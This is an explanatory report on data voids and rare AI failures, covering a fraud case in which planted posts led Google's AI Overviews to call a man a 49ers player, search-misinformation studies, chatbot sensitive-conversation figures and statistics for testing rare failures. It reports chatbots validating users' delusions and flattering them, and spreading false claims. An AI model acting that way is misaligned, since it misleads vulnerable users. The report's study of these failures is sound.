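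Grooming and data voids can both be part of the explanation. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin material of all kinds. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids whether or not anyone planned it, so someone who asks about laboratories in Armenia gets the same links either way.

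### A fake football player

In August 2026, federal prosecutors in Oregon charged 35-year-old Daejon Love and an alleged accomplice with fraud. According to *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2026), Love met women through dating apps and often posed as a wealthy investor or a player for the San Francisco 49ers football team. The two men allegedly persuaded the women to put money into investments that didn't exist. Prosecutors have identified 26 victims and about $1.3 million in payments, an average of roughly $50,000 per victim. Both men are presumed innocent unless convicted.

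Love allegedly filled social media with pictures, videos and stories about his football career, and some of the women looked him up to check it (Prada, 2026, *The Fake NFL Star Who Allegedly Used Google's AI*). Because of his posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player", according to a court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026). He also allegedly posted a screenshot of an AI Overview that described him as one of the team's wide receivers. Neither the team nor the league had ever employed him, according to an FBI affidavit cited in *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (Hong, 2026).

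One woman saw through the story simply by checking the team's roster, according to TMZ's *Woman Says Fake 49ers Player Daejon Love's Story Fell Apart Fast* (2026). But the roster is a poor match for a search for his name, because his name isn't on it. Most of the pages that did contain his name were probably his own. The same problem can arise with almost any private person, because nobody publishes a page saying that an ordinary man is not a football player.

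Few people had reason to search for Love before his arrest, apart from the women he approached. Suppose 100 women had each searched for him ten times in one day. Those 1,000 searches would have been one in 14 million of Google's daily total. If all of them had returned the false claim, Google's overall failure rate that day would have risen by only 0.000007 percentage points, even though the failure rate for those women would have been 100%.

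The rate is unknown, though "occasionally" suggests it was well below 100%. It could still have been high enough to matter, since a worried person may search several times. If one search in five returned the false claim, independently of the others, a woman who searched five times would have had a 67% chance of seeing it at least once. It is also unclear how much of the women's losses these answers caused. Love allegedly had romantic relationships with many of them and showed them fake account balances, so some might have paid anyway. The failure is serious because the false answer reached people while they were trying to check his story.

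### Answering when no page matches

AI Overviews can appear even when Google finds no matching page. *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (Schwartz, 2026) gave examples in October 2026, though Schwartz thought Google had probably been doing this for some time. In one example, the overview suggested that a string of random letters was a typo and asked what the user wanted. That response is harmless and close to an admission that there is nothing to find. Schwartz complains more broadly that Google tries to answer every query, when it would sometimes be better to say that it doesn't know. His examples don't show how often the overviews invent an answer instead.

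A system can abstain from answering and still respond. Google could leave out the overview and show the ordinary links with a warning. A chatbot could report what it found and say how little evidence there was. It might say that the only pages about Ulvexa came from the supplement's seller and that it had found no independent evidence of safety. If asked about Love, it might say that only his own accounts called him a 49ers player and that the team's roster didn't list him. Alyukov and colleagues also propose that search engines pass their warnings about data voids to the chatbots that use those engines. That would require better warnings than Google's banner for low-quality results, which appeared rarely and inconsistently before it disappeared.

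Leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions about controversial news in August 2024 and none a year later, according to a NewsGuard finding quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). Over the same period, the share of answers that spread false claims rose from 18% to 35% (NewsGuard, 2025). Developers had made the chatbots answer more prompts and given them access to the web, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the false-claim rate was still more than 28% in January 2026, on a new set of ten claims.

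Some of the extra answers were correct. NewsGuard sorts every response into false claims, refusals and debunks, so the share of debunks must have risen from 51% to 65%. The comparison is rough because the claims changed between audits, but it suggests that chatbots replaced refusals with correct answers roughly as often as with false ones. A chatbot that declined every question about a disputed subject would also withhold the correct answers. It would do better to abstain only when its search finds a single source or several that copy one another.

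Some scoring methods discourage chatbots from declining to answer. In its June 2025 audit, NewsGuard reported a "fail rate" that counted refusals together with false claims. Under that rule, a chatbot that doesn't know the answer can improve its score only by guessing.

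## Who asks the queries that lead to data voids

The women who looked up Daejon Love were trying to find out whether he was telling the truth. Other people already know which unreliable website they want and search for it by name. Some researchers think people mostly stumble on bad information, often while checking a claim, while others think people mostly go looking for it and search engines take them to it.

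If people stumble into data voids, a company needs to test its model on questions from ordinary users who have just heard something odd, but if people seek out bad sources, it could focus its tests on a small group with unusual habits. Whether a company owes less protection to people who choose what they see is a separate question about fairness.

### Searching to check a news story

The best evidence that people stumble on bad information comes from Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They ran five experiments in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. Each time, they picked popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites and asked participants whether each article's central claim was true. An article counted as false if that was the most common verdict among a panel of professional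 fact-checkers.

In study 1, the researchers randomly chose some participants and encouraged them to search online before answering. This raised the probability of rating a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%, which implies that about 30% of the other participants believed the false articles. Study 5 had a similar design, but participants in the search group had to use Google, and the increase was 10.7 percentage points. In studies 2, 3 and 4, the same people rated an article before and after searching.

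| Study | Articles | Rise in belief in false articles | Rise in belief in true articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 48 hours old | 5.7 points | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Up to 48 hours old | 7.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 3 | Those from study 2, months later | 6.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 4 | About COVID-19, up to 72 hours old | 6.7 points | 3.0 points |
| 5 | Up to 72 hours old | 10.7 points | 15 points |

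In study 2, 17.6% of people who had first rated a false article as false changed their rating to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true changed their rating to false. The effect in study 3 was nearly as large, although fact-checkers had had months to publish corrections. Aslett and colleagues point out that most false stories never get a fact-check.

Studies 1 and 5 are the most convincing because they compared randomly assigned groups. In the other three, some of the change could have come from participants thinking about the article a second time. It is also somewhat uncertain which articles were false, because the fact-checkers often disagreed. When Aslett and colleagues rechecked four of the studies using only articles with a firmer verdict, the effect was still in the same direction, but in two of them it was no longer statistically significant on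 the main measure.

Searching also tended to raise belief in true articles, though the increases in studies 2 and 4 could have been due to chance. Searching therefore seems to have made many participants readier to believe whatever article they were checking, rather than simply making them worse at judging the news. In study 5, the increase was 23 points for true articles from low-quality sites and 9 points for those from mainstream sites, which many participants already believed.

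In Study 5, a browser extension also saved the first ten Google results for most of the participants who searched. Of the people who looked up a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those who looked up a true one. Belief in false articles was higher than in the control group among people whose results included unreliable sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones.

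That pattern is consistent with data voids causing the false beliefs, but it is not causal evidence. The researchers randomized who was assigned to search, but not who saw good or bad results. The results depended partly on what each person typed, and a person who types a careless query may also be quicker to believe a false story. To separate the effect of the results from the effect of the person, an experimenter would have to show different results to people who typed the same query.

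### Copied headlines and borrowed phrases

About 9% of the queries in study 5 were the exact headline or web address of the article. When the article was false, 77% of these copied queries returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of that gap exists because searching for a headline tends to return the article itself. With the original article excluded, the figures were 57% and 18%.

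People with lower digital literacy, meaning less skill and familiarity with the internet, copied more often. An increase of one standard deviation in digital literacy was associated with a drop of 3.4 percentage points in the chance of copying, which is large given that the average was 9%. People who shared the article's political outlook were slightly more likely to see unreliable results, but the difference could be due to chance.

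Copying would account for only a minority of the bad results, however, because most people don't do it. Out of every 1,000 queries about false articles, roughly 90 would be copies, and about 69 of those would return an unreliable source. The other 910 queries would return one about 191 times, so nearly three-quarters of the bad results would go to people who had typed something else.

People can also search for a phrase from a headline without copying the whole headline. One false article in study 5 warned that lockdowns and vaccine mandates had put the United States at risk of an "engineered famine". None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable source, but 63% of those with "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had written plenty about famine but had little reason to call it engineered. This is only one article, but it shows that adding one word to a search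 can take someone from a well-covered subject into a data void.

Fieldwork by the sociologist Francesca Tripodi helps explain where such phrases come from. For *Searching for Alternative Facts* (Tripodi, 2018), she spent eight months studying two Republican groups in Virginia, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The people she met were mostly upper-middle-class conservative Christians. They read and compared original documents the way they had learned to study the Bible, a habit Tripodi calls "scriptural inference", and they checked what journalists said on Google, which they regarded as neutral. Searches made in good faith could still lead them back to what they already believed, because the words they typed often came from the sources they trusted.

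One of Tripodi's examples is "collusion delusion", a dismissive phrase for the claim that Donald Trump's campaign had colluded with Russia. According to the Benton Institute's *How ‘Googling it’ can send conservatives down secret rabbit holes*, she said no mainstream outlet had used the phrase, but the television host Tucker Carlson had. When someone typed "Russia collusion", Google's first suggestion for the next word was "delusion". A viewer who accepted it would have been searching with one side's vocabulary. Tripodi, Garcia and Marwick argue that disinformation becomes more participatory when pundits prepare an audience to "do their own research", because the audience then helps find the evidence.

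Fieldwork in two groups can't show how common this is, or whether conservatives do it more than others. But the process doesn't seem to depend on politics, since any community with its own vocabulary, such as a forum for parents or for people with a rare illness, could teach its members phrases that few outsiders use. These people fit neither account neatly, because they choose whom to listen to, and therefore which words they learn, but may sincerely want to know whether a claim is true.

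### Searches that name an unreliable site

*Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that people go looking for bad information. It analyzed about 14 billion results pages from Bing. Some of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns Bing, and so had access to data that outsiders rarely see. One sample, from summer 2022, favored popular queries, and another, from spring 2023, consisted largely of rare ones. Both covered only queries that had led at least once to one of roughly 8,000 websites rated by NewsGuard.

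To separate navigational searches for unreliable sites from other searches, the researchers listed phrases that more than 1,000 people had used in a month and that led to the home page of an unreliable site over 80% of the time. The list included "breitbart", the name of a right-wing news site, and the misspelling "bright bart". They counted any query containing one of these phrases as navigational.

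These searches made up only 0.88% of the 2022 sample and 1.62% of the 2023 sample, yet they produced just over 82% of the visits to unreliable sites in both. Someone who named an unreliable site went on to visit one about nine times in ten, compared with three or four times in a thousand for everyone else. Greene and colleagues conclude that users' choices, rather than search algorithms, drive most visits from search to unreliable sites.

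The split between navigational and other searches was less one-sided for the unreliable sites people saw than for those they clicked. Navigational searches accounted for 15.37% of the appearances of unreliable sites in the 2022 sample and 46.98% in the 2023 sample. The article's text reverses these two percentages, but its table lists them in this order, which is the only one that fits the other results. In the 2023 sample, unreliable sites were 54 times as likely to appear in navigational searches as in other searches. If navigational searches were 1.62% of the total, they should account for about 47% of appearances.

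By this measure, most people who saw a link to an unreliable site hadn't asked for one. Such links appeared on 1.4% of the 12.6 billion pages in the 2022 sample, or about 176 million, and about 150 million of those came from searches that didn't name an unreliable site. Few of the links led to a click, and an unreliable site can publish accurate articles, so this is far from a count of people misled. But with this many searches, even a low percentage can leave room for many people to be misled.

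The findings about navigational searches also have little to do with data voids. Someone who types "breitbart" wants a site that exists, and Bing finds it. The query isn't rare either, since a phrase needed more than 1,000 users to qualify. The classification is a little too broad for the conclusion it supports. A person who typed "fbi corruption report bright bart" counted as navigating to a site, but might equally have been trying to check a story they had seen there. And because Greene and colleagues couldn't follow individuals over time, they don't know how people came to prefer these sites. An earlier search or a recommendation might have led people to them.

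### A small group of heavy users

If people seek out unreliable news, a few enthusiasts should account for most of it. Robertson, Green and colleagues tested this in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) by installing a browser extension on the computers of several hundred American volunteers. *Nature* published the study in 2023, and its lead author also led the later audit of Google's warning banners. The extension recorded the links that Google showed people and the pages they visited. The researchers then calculated how few participants accounted for 90% of the unreliable news.

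| Unreliable news that participants | Share behind 90% of it, 2018 | Share behind 90% of it, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw in Google's results | 31.3% | 25.1% |
| Visited from Google's results | 28.2% | 7.2% |
| Visited by any route | 12.0% | 11.9% |

In 2020, about a quarter of participants accounted for most of the unreliable news that Google displayed, but only 7.2%, or around 33 people, accounted for most of the resulting visits. The heaviest visitors tended to be older people who identified as strong Republicans. Google didn't show this group consistently more unreliable news than it showed others, and demographics and the queries people typed largely explained the small differences that did appear. Borrowed phrases may still play a role, because people can choose a query without knowing where it leads.

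Heavy use of unreliable news was unusual in a different experiment. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tracked the browsing of 968 Americans. More than 65% visited no unreliable news site in the two to three weeks before the experiment began. Only 1.5% read news with an average reliability score below NewsGuard's passing mark.

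Research on social media has produced similar results. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, review studies in which 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 American election, and 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels. They conclude that exposure to such content is low on average and concentrated in a fringe with strong motives to seek it out. They still want platforms to measure exposure among both typical users and the heaviest consumers, among whom they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest. They also warn that most of the research comes from the United States and Western Europe, and that people elsewhere may see more false content.

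Budak and colleagues want to measure the "tail" of people who see a great deal of bad material, which is different from the tail of rare queries. Someone who reads an unreliable site every morning may reach it with a very common query. A company that monitored only the users who consume the most misinformation would probably miss a person who asks one strange question a year and gets a dangerous answer.

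Concentration is also weaker evidence of deliberate seeking when the event is rare. Suppose 1,000 people all have the same small chance of encountering a data void, and researchers record 50 encounters in a month. At most 50 people had those encounters, so 5% or fewer of the participants account for all of them, even though nobody sought them out. To show that some people are more prone to encountering data voids, researchers would have to track participants long enough to see the same people do so repeatedly. The social media studies involve far more exposures, so chance can't explain most of the concentration there. Nobody has published an equivalent study of data voids.

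### Beliefs and clicks

The two bodies of research conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested whether people believed a particular story after searching for information about it. Greene and colleagues counted clicks on websites, most of which came from people who had searched for the site by name.

An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose 10,000 people use a search engine. A hundred of them search for an unreliable site by name, and 90 click through to it. The other 9,900 are looking for information, and 20 of them click on a link to an unreliable site. People who named a site account for 90 of the 110 clicks, or 82%. But suppose 120 of the 9,900 saw an unreliable headline in their results, and 30 of those came to believe a false story. At least ten of the 30 never clicked on the link, so the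 click data would miss them. Many of the 90 who visited a favorite site may have already believed its stories.

The studies also start from different sets of searches. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues began with articles that fact-checkers had judged false, and 38% of the people who looked them up saw an unreliable source. Greene and colleagues averaged over billions of searches, nearly all unrelated to any false story, and got about 1%. They criticize earlier research for examining only queries about conspiracy theories, and they are right that such research can't show how common the problem is. But their average can't be used to estimate how likely someone who has just read a false story is to see an unreliable source when searching for it.

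On balance, the evidence suggests that navigational searches explain most visits to unreliable sites, and that searches for information explain most encounters with data voids. The second claim is an inference, because nobody has taken a representative sample of queries that lead to voids and asked the people who made them what they wanted. The sample used to audit Google's banners consisted of searches that people had shared as links, so it isn't representative.

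Clicks could be an even poorer guide in AI search, because a user can read an unreliable page's claims in the written answer without clicking on anything. The low click rates that Greene and colleagues found for ordinary searches may therefore be less reassuring for a product that writes answers.

Discussions of this subject often cite the "search engine manipulation effect", a term Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson introduced in 2015. Robertson and colleagues summarize it as referring to lab experiments in which politically biased rankings influenced people's opinions. Such rankings could occur on a very common query with thousands of good pages, such as the name of a presidential candidate. The effect supports the view that the order of results can change minds, but it provides no information about who asks rare queries or why.

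### Asking a chatbot for confirmation

There is much less evidence about chatbots. No one has published a chatbot study that, like Greene and colleagues', separates people who want a particular bad source from people who want an answer. Companies have published figures on conversations in which users showed signs of distress or false beliefs. These figures give some idea of how common sensitive conversations are and what users want from them, but they don't measure data voids.

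OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates both as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages.

| Possible sign in a conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

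The Australian Psychological Society converted the first two user percentages into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million users. If the shares have stayed the same, they would represent about 840,000 and 1.8 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users in September 2026. The choice of unit also matters for testing, because a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one with signs of psychosis or mania, while a sample of 10,000 users would contain about seven people who had shown them that week.

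These figures count sensitive conversations, whether ChatGPT handled them well or badly. OpenAI reported that an update cut the rate of answers that fell short of its guidelines by about 65% in conversations about severe mental health symptoms, but it didn't publish the rate itself. In a test on more than 1,000 such conversations, the updated model complied with the guidelines 92% of the time, up from 27%. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 8% isn't a real-world failure rate.

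The prevalence estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough of the real cases. When the condition is this rare, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those false alarms would be about 0.05% of all users, which is most of the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania.

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, led a study of both the users and the answers in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to check these conversations for "disempowerment potential", which includes the risk that a conversation will distort what the user believes, values or does. They found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly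 1,100, in which Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied made-up information. About one conversation in 300 showed that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of an acute crisis.

Anthropic's 0.076% doesn't confirm OpenAI's 0.07%, because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's is the share of conversations in which the chatbot may have done harm, while OpenAI's is the share of people who may have been unwell, whatever the chatbot said to them. Anthropic's own results show that these can differ widely. Even if every severe distortion had involved a severely vulnerable user, fewer than a quarter of the conversations with such users would have contained one.

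The users in these conversations behaved more like people who go looking for something than people who come across it by accident. Sharma and colleagues looked more closely at about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting reality, and found that the most common cause was Claude agreeing with what the user already thought. Outright fabrication was rare. Users typically asked for validation, got it and built on it, and in most cases the distortion grew during the conversation. Some came to believe in elaborate plots against them, with Claude treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof.

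Yet these people weren't choosing an unreliable source the way someone who types "breitbart" does. Some asked Claude "am I crazy?", which is at least partly a request for a second opinion. They resemble the participants who searched for a false article and found several more like it, except that here the supporting evidence came from the chatbot itself. The most common subject of distortion was what another person secretly thought or felt. The web probably has no reliable page about whether a particular man loves a particular woman, so many of these questions are also data voids in a loose sense, though a chatbot can always produce a reply.

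An average can hide such failures. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, and under 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for health and wellness. A score based on user satisfaction could even reward the failures. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. That was also true when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because they didn't know it was false.

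The Anthropic figures cover only one company's chatbot, and Claude models classified the conversations, although their ratings were usually close to human ratings in a check. The researchers also analyzed each conversation separately, so a thousand bad conversations could have involved a thousand people or far fewer.

OpenAI's weekly figures also don't show how many different people are affected over a year. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week and they are the same people every week, the yearly share is still 0.15%. If they are different people each week, it is as high as 7.8%. Neither company has published the data needed to tell where the actual share falls between those extremes.

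## What a clean test says about the true failure rate

OpenAI and Anthropic drew those figures from past conversations. Before a release, a developer has to estimate failure rates from a test, which may not produce a single example of a rare failure. A clean test, meaning one with no failures, limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but doesn't prove that it is zero. The limit depends mainly on how many answers the developer checked.

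### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of queries, and a tester checks *n* independent answers. Each answer has a 1 − *p* chance of being fine, so the chance that all of them are fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the failure rate is one in 1,000 and the test has 520 questions, that chance is 59%. Kaur (2026) calculated this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

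The upper limit is the failure rate *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. Statisticians call 3/*n* an upper 95% confidence bound because a clean test would have less than a 5% chance if the true rate were any higher. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

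The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming no deaths or complications from endoscopic operations. A surgeon who has treated 100 patients without a death could still have a true death rate of up to 3%.

| Answers checked, with no failures | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow per billion answers |
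|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 5.7 million |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 |
| 1.3 million | about 1 in 433,000 | 2,300 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The true failure rate could be just under the bound of 3/*n* or a thousand times lower, so the bound is not an estimate of it. Using the bound as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations, according to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022). For example, if one model has passed 10,000 queries and another a million, a developer who treated their bounds as failure rates would conclude that the first model fails 100 times as often, when the only known difference is the size of the test.

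A clean test is much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur compares the odds that a model has some suspected failure rate rather than half that rate. If the suspected rate is one in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts cuts those odds by a factor of about 14. If it is one in 10,000, the same run lowers them by less than 3%, while a single failure would nearly double them. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 questions, so a clean run on it would rule out a failure rate above about one in 700.

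### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met that limit would fail about once in ten billion hours. On average, a tester would wait more than a million years to see one failure when running a single copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies at once.

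Chatbots are easier to test in this respect. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. A developer can run millions of chatbot queries in parallel, so three million clean trials, enough to put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in a million, is a realistic goal. But Butler and Finelli also pointed out that someone has to check whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

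Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run without failure for a time *t*₀. For that observer, the chance that the system survives for a further time *t* is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that has answered 1.3 million queries without a failure has an even chance of failing within the next 1.3 million. At the rate of 2.5 billion prompts a day that ChatGPT was receiving in July 2025, it would receive that many in about 45 seconds.

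An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can be more optimistic. But Littlewood and Strigini found that 1,000 hours of testing can show that a system will probably run for a million hours without failing only if the observer essentially believed it beforehand. Engineers can sometimes justify such confidence by making only small changes to a design with a long record. That is harder for a new AI model, since nobody has a good measure of how similar it is to the previous one.

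Finding and fixing failures also brings diminishing returns. In one set of test data Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. The most frequent faults show up first, so each later fix removes a smaller part of the problem. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule this out only by running the changed system for a long time. A developer who retrains a model to remove a rare failure therefore can't assume the old model's clean record still applies.

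Such measurements can still be useful despite these limits. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for Britain's Ministry of Defence, concluded that the methods are valuable for the software they suit, though they don't suit all software. For a chatbot, running enough queries is often easier than choosing the right ones and grading the answers accurately.

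### Related queries and unrealistic ones

The rule of three assumes that each query provides new information, but testers often write one query and many variations of it, which tend to succeed or fail together. If a test of 100,000 queries consists of 1,000 questions with 100 wordings each, and the wording never affects the result, the tester has run only 1,000 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then one in 333 instead of one in 33,000.

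The wording usually matters somewhat. Statisticians use a correlation, ρ, to measure how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *n* queries in groups of *m*, the effective sample size is about *n* divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 100,000 queries provide about as much information as 29,000 independent ones. Kaur cautions that putting this smaller number into the rule of three gives only an approximation.

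The same problem arises when a human expert tries to break a model. If the expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the answer to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial because they aren't independent.

Repeating a query helps find rare outputs but not rare queries. In a test of Claude 2 that Kaur discusses, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one harmful answer. This gives a failure rate per prompt of 1.2%, with a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09%. The failure rate per answer can't be calculated because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. That number is needed to estimate how many users would see a failure, because users receive individual answers.

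The test queries must also resemble the ones that people will ask. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The test sets can still be useful, since their designers meant them to resemble attacks rather than ordinary use. But a clean result on one set of queries places no limit on the failure rate for another unless there is some reason to think that the model behaves similarly on both. A model could pass every AdvBench prompt and still mishandle most questions about obscure supplements.

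### Graders that make mistakes

A million answers are too many for people to read, so developers use a language model to grade them. When failures are rare, even a good grader's false alarms can outnumber the real failures. This may be the case in OpenAI's estimates of psychosis and mania.

Suppose one answer in 100,000 is a real failure. The grader catches 90% of failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000. A test of a million answers would give roughly the following results.

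| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 real failures | 9 | 1 |
| 999,990 good answers | 1,000 | 998,990 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 is a real failure, and the apparent failure rate is about 100 times the true one. If the developer knew the false-alarm rate exactly, they could subtract the expected 1,000 false alarms. However, the actual number of false alarms would vary by about 32 either way by chance, which is more than three times the 10 real failures. A small error in the assumed false-alarm rate would also distort the estimate. If the rate were 1.01 per 1,000 instead of 1, there would be 10 more false alarms, as many as there are real failures.

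The rule of three applies to the grader as well. To show that a grader's false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000, a developer would need to check about 3,000 good answers and find that the grader flagged none of them. In the audit of AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues, two people checked 100 judgments. A check of that size can show that a grader is broadly reliable, but not that it is accurate enough to count failures this rare.

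People can remove most of the false alarms by reviewing the 1,009 flagged answers, which is far less work than reading a million, but they won't find the failure that the grader missed. A clean test is weaker evidence if the grader misses some failures. If it catches 90% of them, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 3.3/*n*, and if it catches only 50%, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

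The grader's average sensitivity may not reflect how well it catches failures in data voids. A grader that checks answers against the web will find the same few bad pages as the chatbot, and may approve the answer because it matches them. If the grader never catches a certain kind of failure, even a billion clean results provide no evidence about how often that failure happens.

### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

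A developer who fixes the failures found in a test still has to worry about kinds that never appeared in it. While breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a simple way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once, divided by the sample size.

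Suppose a tester checks 100,000 answers and finds 12 failures. Seven are invented drug doses, three are made-up court cases, one is a false accusation against a private person, and one recommends a poisonous mushroom. Two kinds of failure appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next answer fails in a new way is two in 100,000. Over a billion answers, that would be about 20,000 failures of kinds the tester has never seen.

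This works because the next answer is in much the same position as a test answer that the tester has set aside. If the tester set aside each of the 100,000 answers in turn, only the false accusation and the mushroom would show a kind of failure missing from the rest. The chance that the next answer shows a new kind of failure should therefore be about 2 in 100,000.

An estimate based on two answers is rough, since another sample could easily have contained no one-off kinds, or four. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee that allows an error of up to 1.6 percentage points for a sample of 100,000, at 95% confidence. That is enough to tell whether 5% or 20% of queries are of a new kind, but far too coarse for rates of a few in 100,000. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can estimate the chance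 of something new with reliable relative accuracy in every case without assuming something about how common the different kinds are.

The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts the answers. Counting every wording as a separate kind creates more one-off kinds and raises the estimate. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) treats its own Good–Turing figures as upper bounds because its method of grouping text keeps paraphrases apart. Groups that are too broad make the estimate too low. If the tester in the example had put all 12 failures under "false information", there would be no one-off kinds and the estimate would be zero.

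Software testers have used this approach for some time. *STADS* (2018) compares finding new behavior in a program to discovering new species in ecology. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if a long test has exposed no errors, the first error would be a new species, so the next input is no more likely to cause an error than to reveal a new species. This argument wouldn't hold for a chatbot if the tester sorted queries only by topic, because the chatbot could give a rare bad answer on a topic already tested.

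Two papers from 2026 adapt the method to AI. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* develops a bound on the total probability of unseen failures that stays valid when developers decide when to stop testing as the results arrive. The ordinary calculation assumes that they fixed the size of the test in advance. *Blind-Spot Mass* estimates how much of a system's real use falls into situations with too little test data, including those that the test covered only a few times. This is useful because a kind of query that appeared ten times without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 26%.

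### Sampling data voids separately

If a developer knows where failures are likely, they can use stratified sampling to test those queries more heavily. They divide the traffic into groups, test each group separately, and combine the results, weighting each group by its share of the traffic.

Suppose data voids make up 0.5% of a chatbot's queries and the chatbot gives a harmful answer to 2% of them. A uniform sample of 100,000 queries would contain about 500 voids and yield about ten failures. A sample of 10,000 void queries would be a tenth of the size and yield about 200 failures. A uniform sample would need two million queries to yield that many.

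The larger number of failures makes the estimate much more precise. With ten failures among 500 void queries, the failure rate in voids could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3.7%. With 200 among 10,000, the range is about 1.7% to 2.3%. The developer would also have 200 failures to study, which could help explain what goes wrong.

To estimate the effect on all users, the developer multiplies the failure rate on void queries by their share of all queries. A failure rate of 2% on 0.5% of queries adds 100 failures per million queries, or 100,000 per billion. The total doubles if voids actually make up 1% of queries and halves if they make up 0.25%. Testing more void queries doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

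The audit of Google's warning banners showed that the share of voids is hard to measure. A developer can count the voids in a uniform sample of real queries without grading any answers, but false alarms can inflate that count too.

The 10,000 void queries must also be typical of the ones users ask. A sample taken from conspiracy forums might have a very different failure rate from a sample of parents' questions about supplements. The developer still has to test the other 99.5% of queries. If a sample of 90,000 ordinary queries produced no failures, there could still be as many as about 33 failures per million, a third as many as the voids cause in this example.

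### OpenAI's deployment simulation

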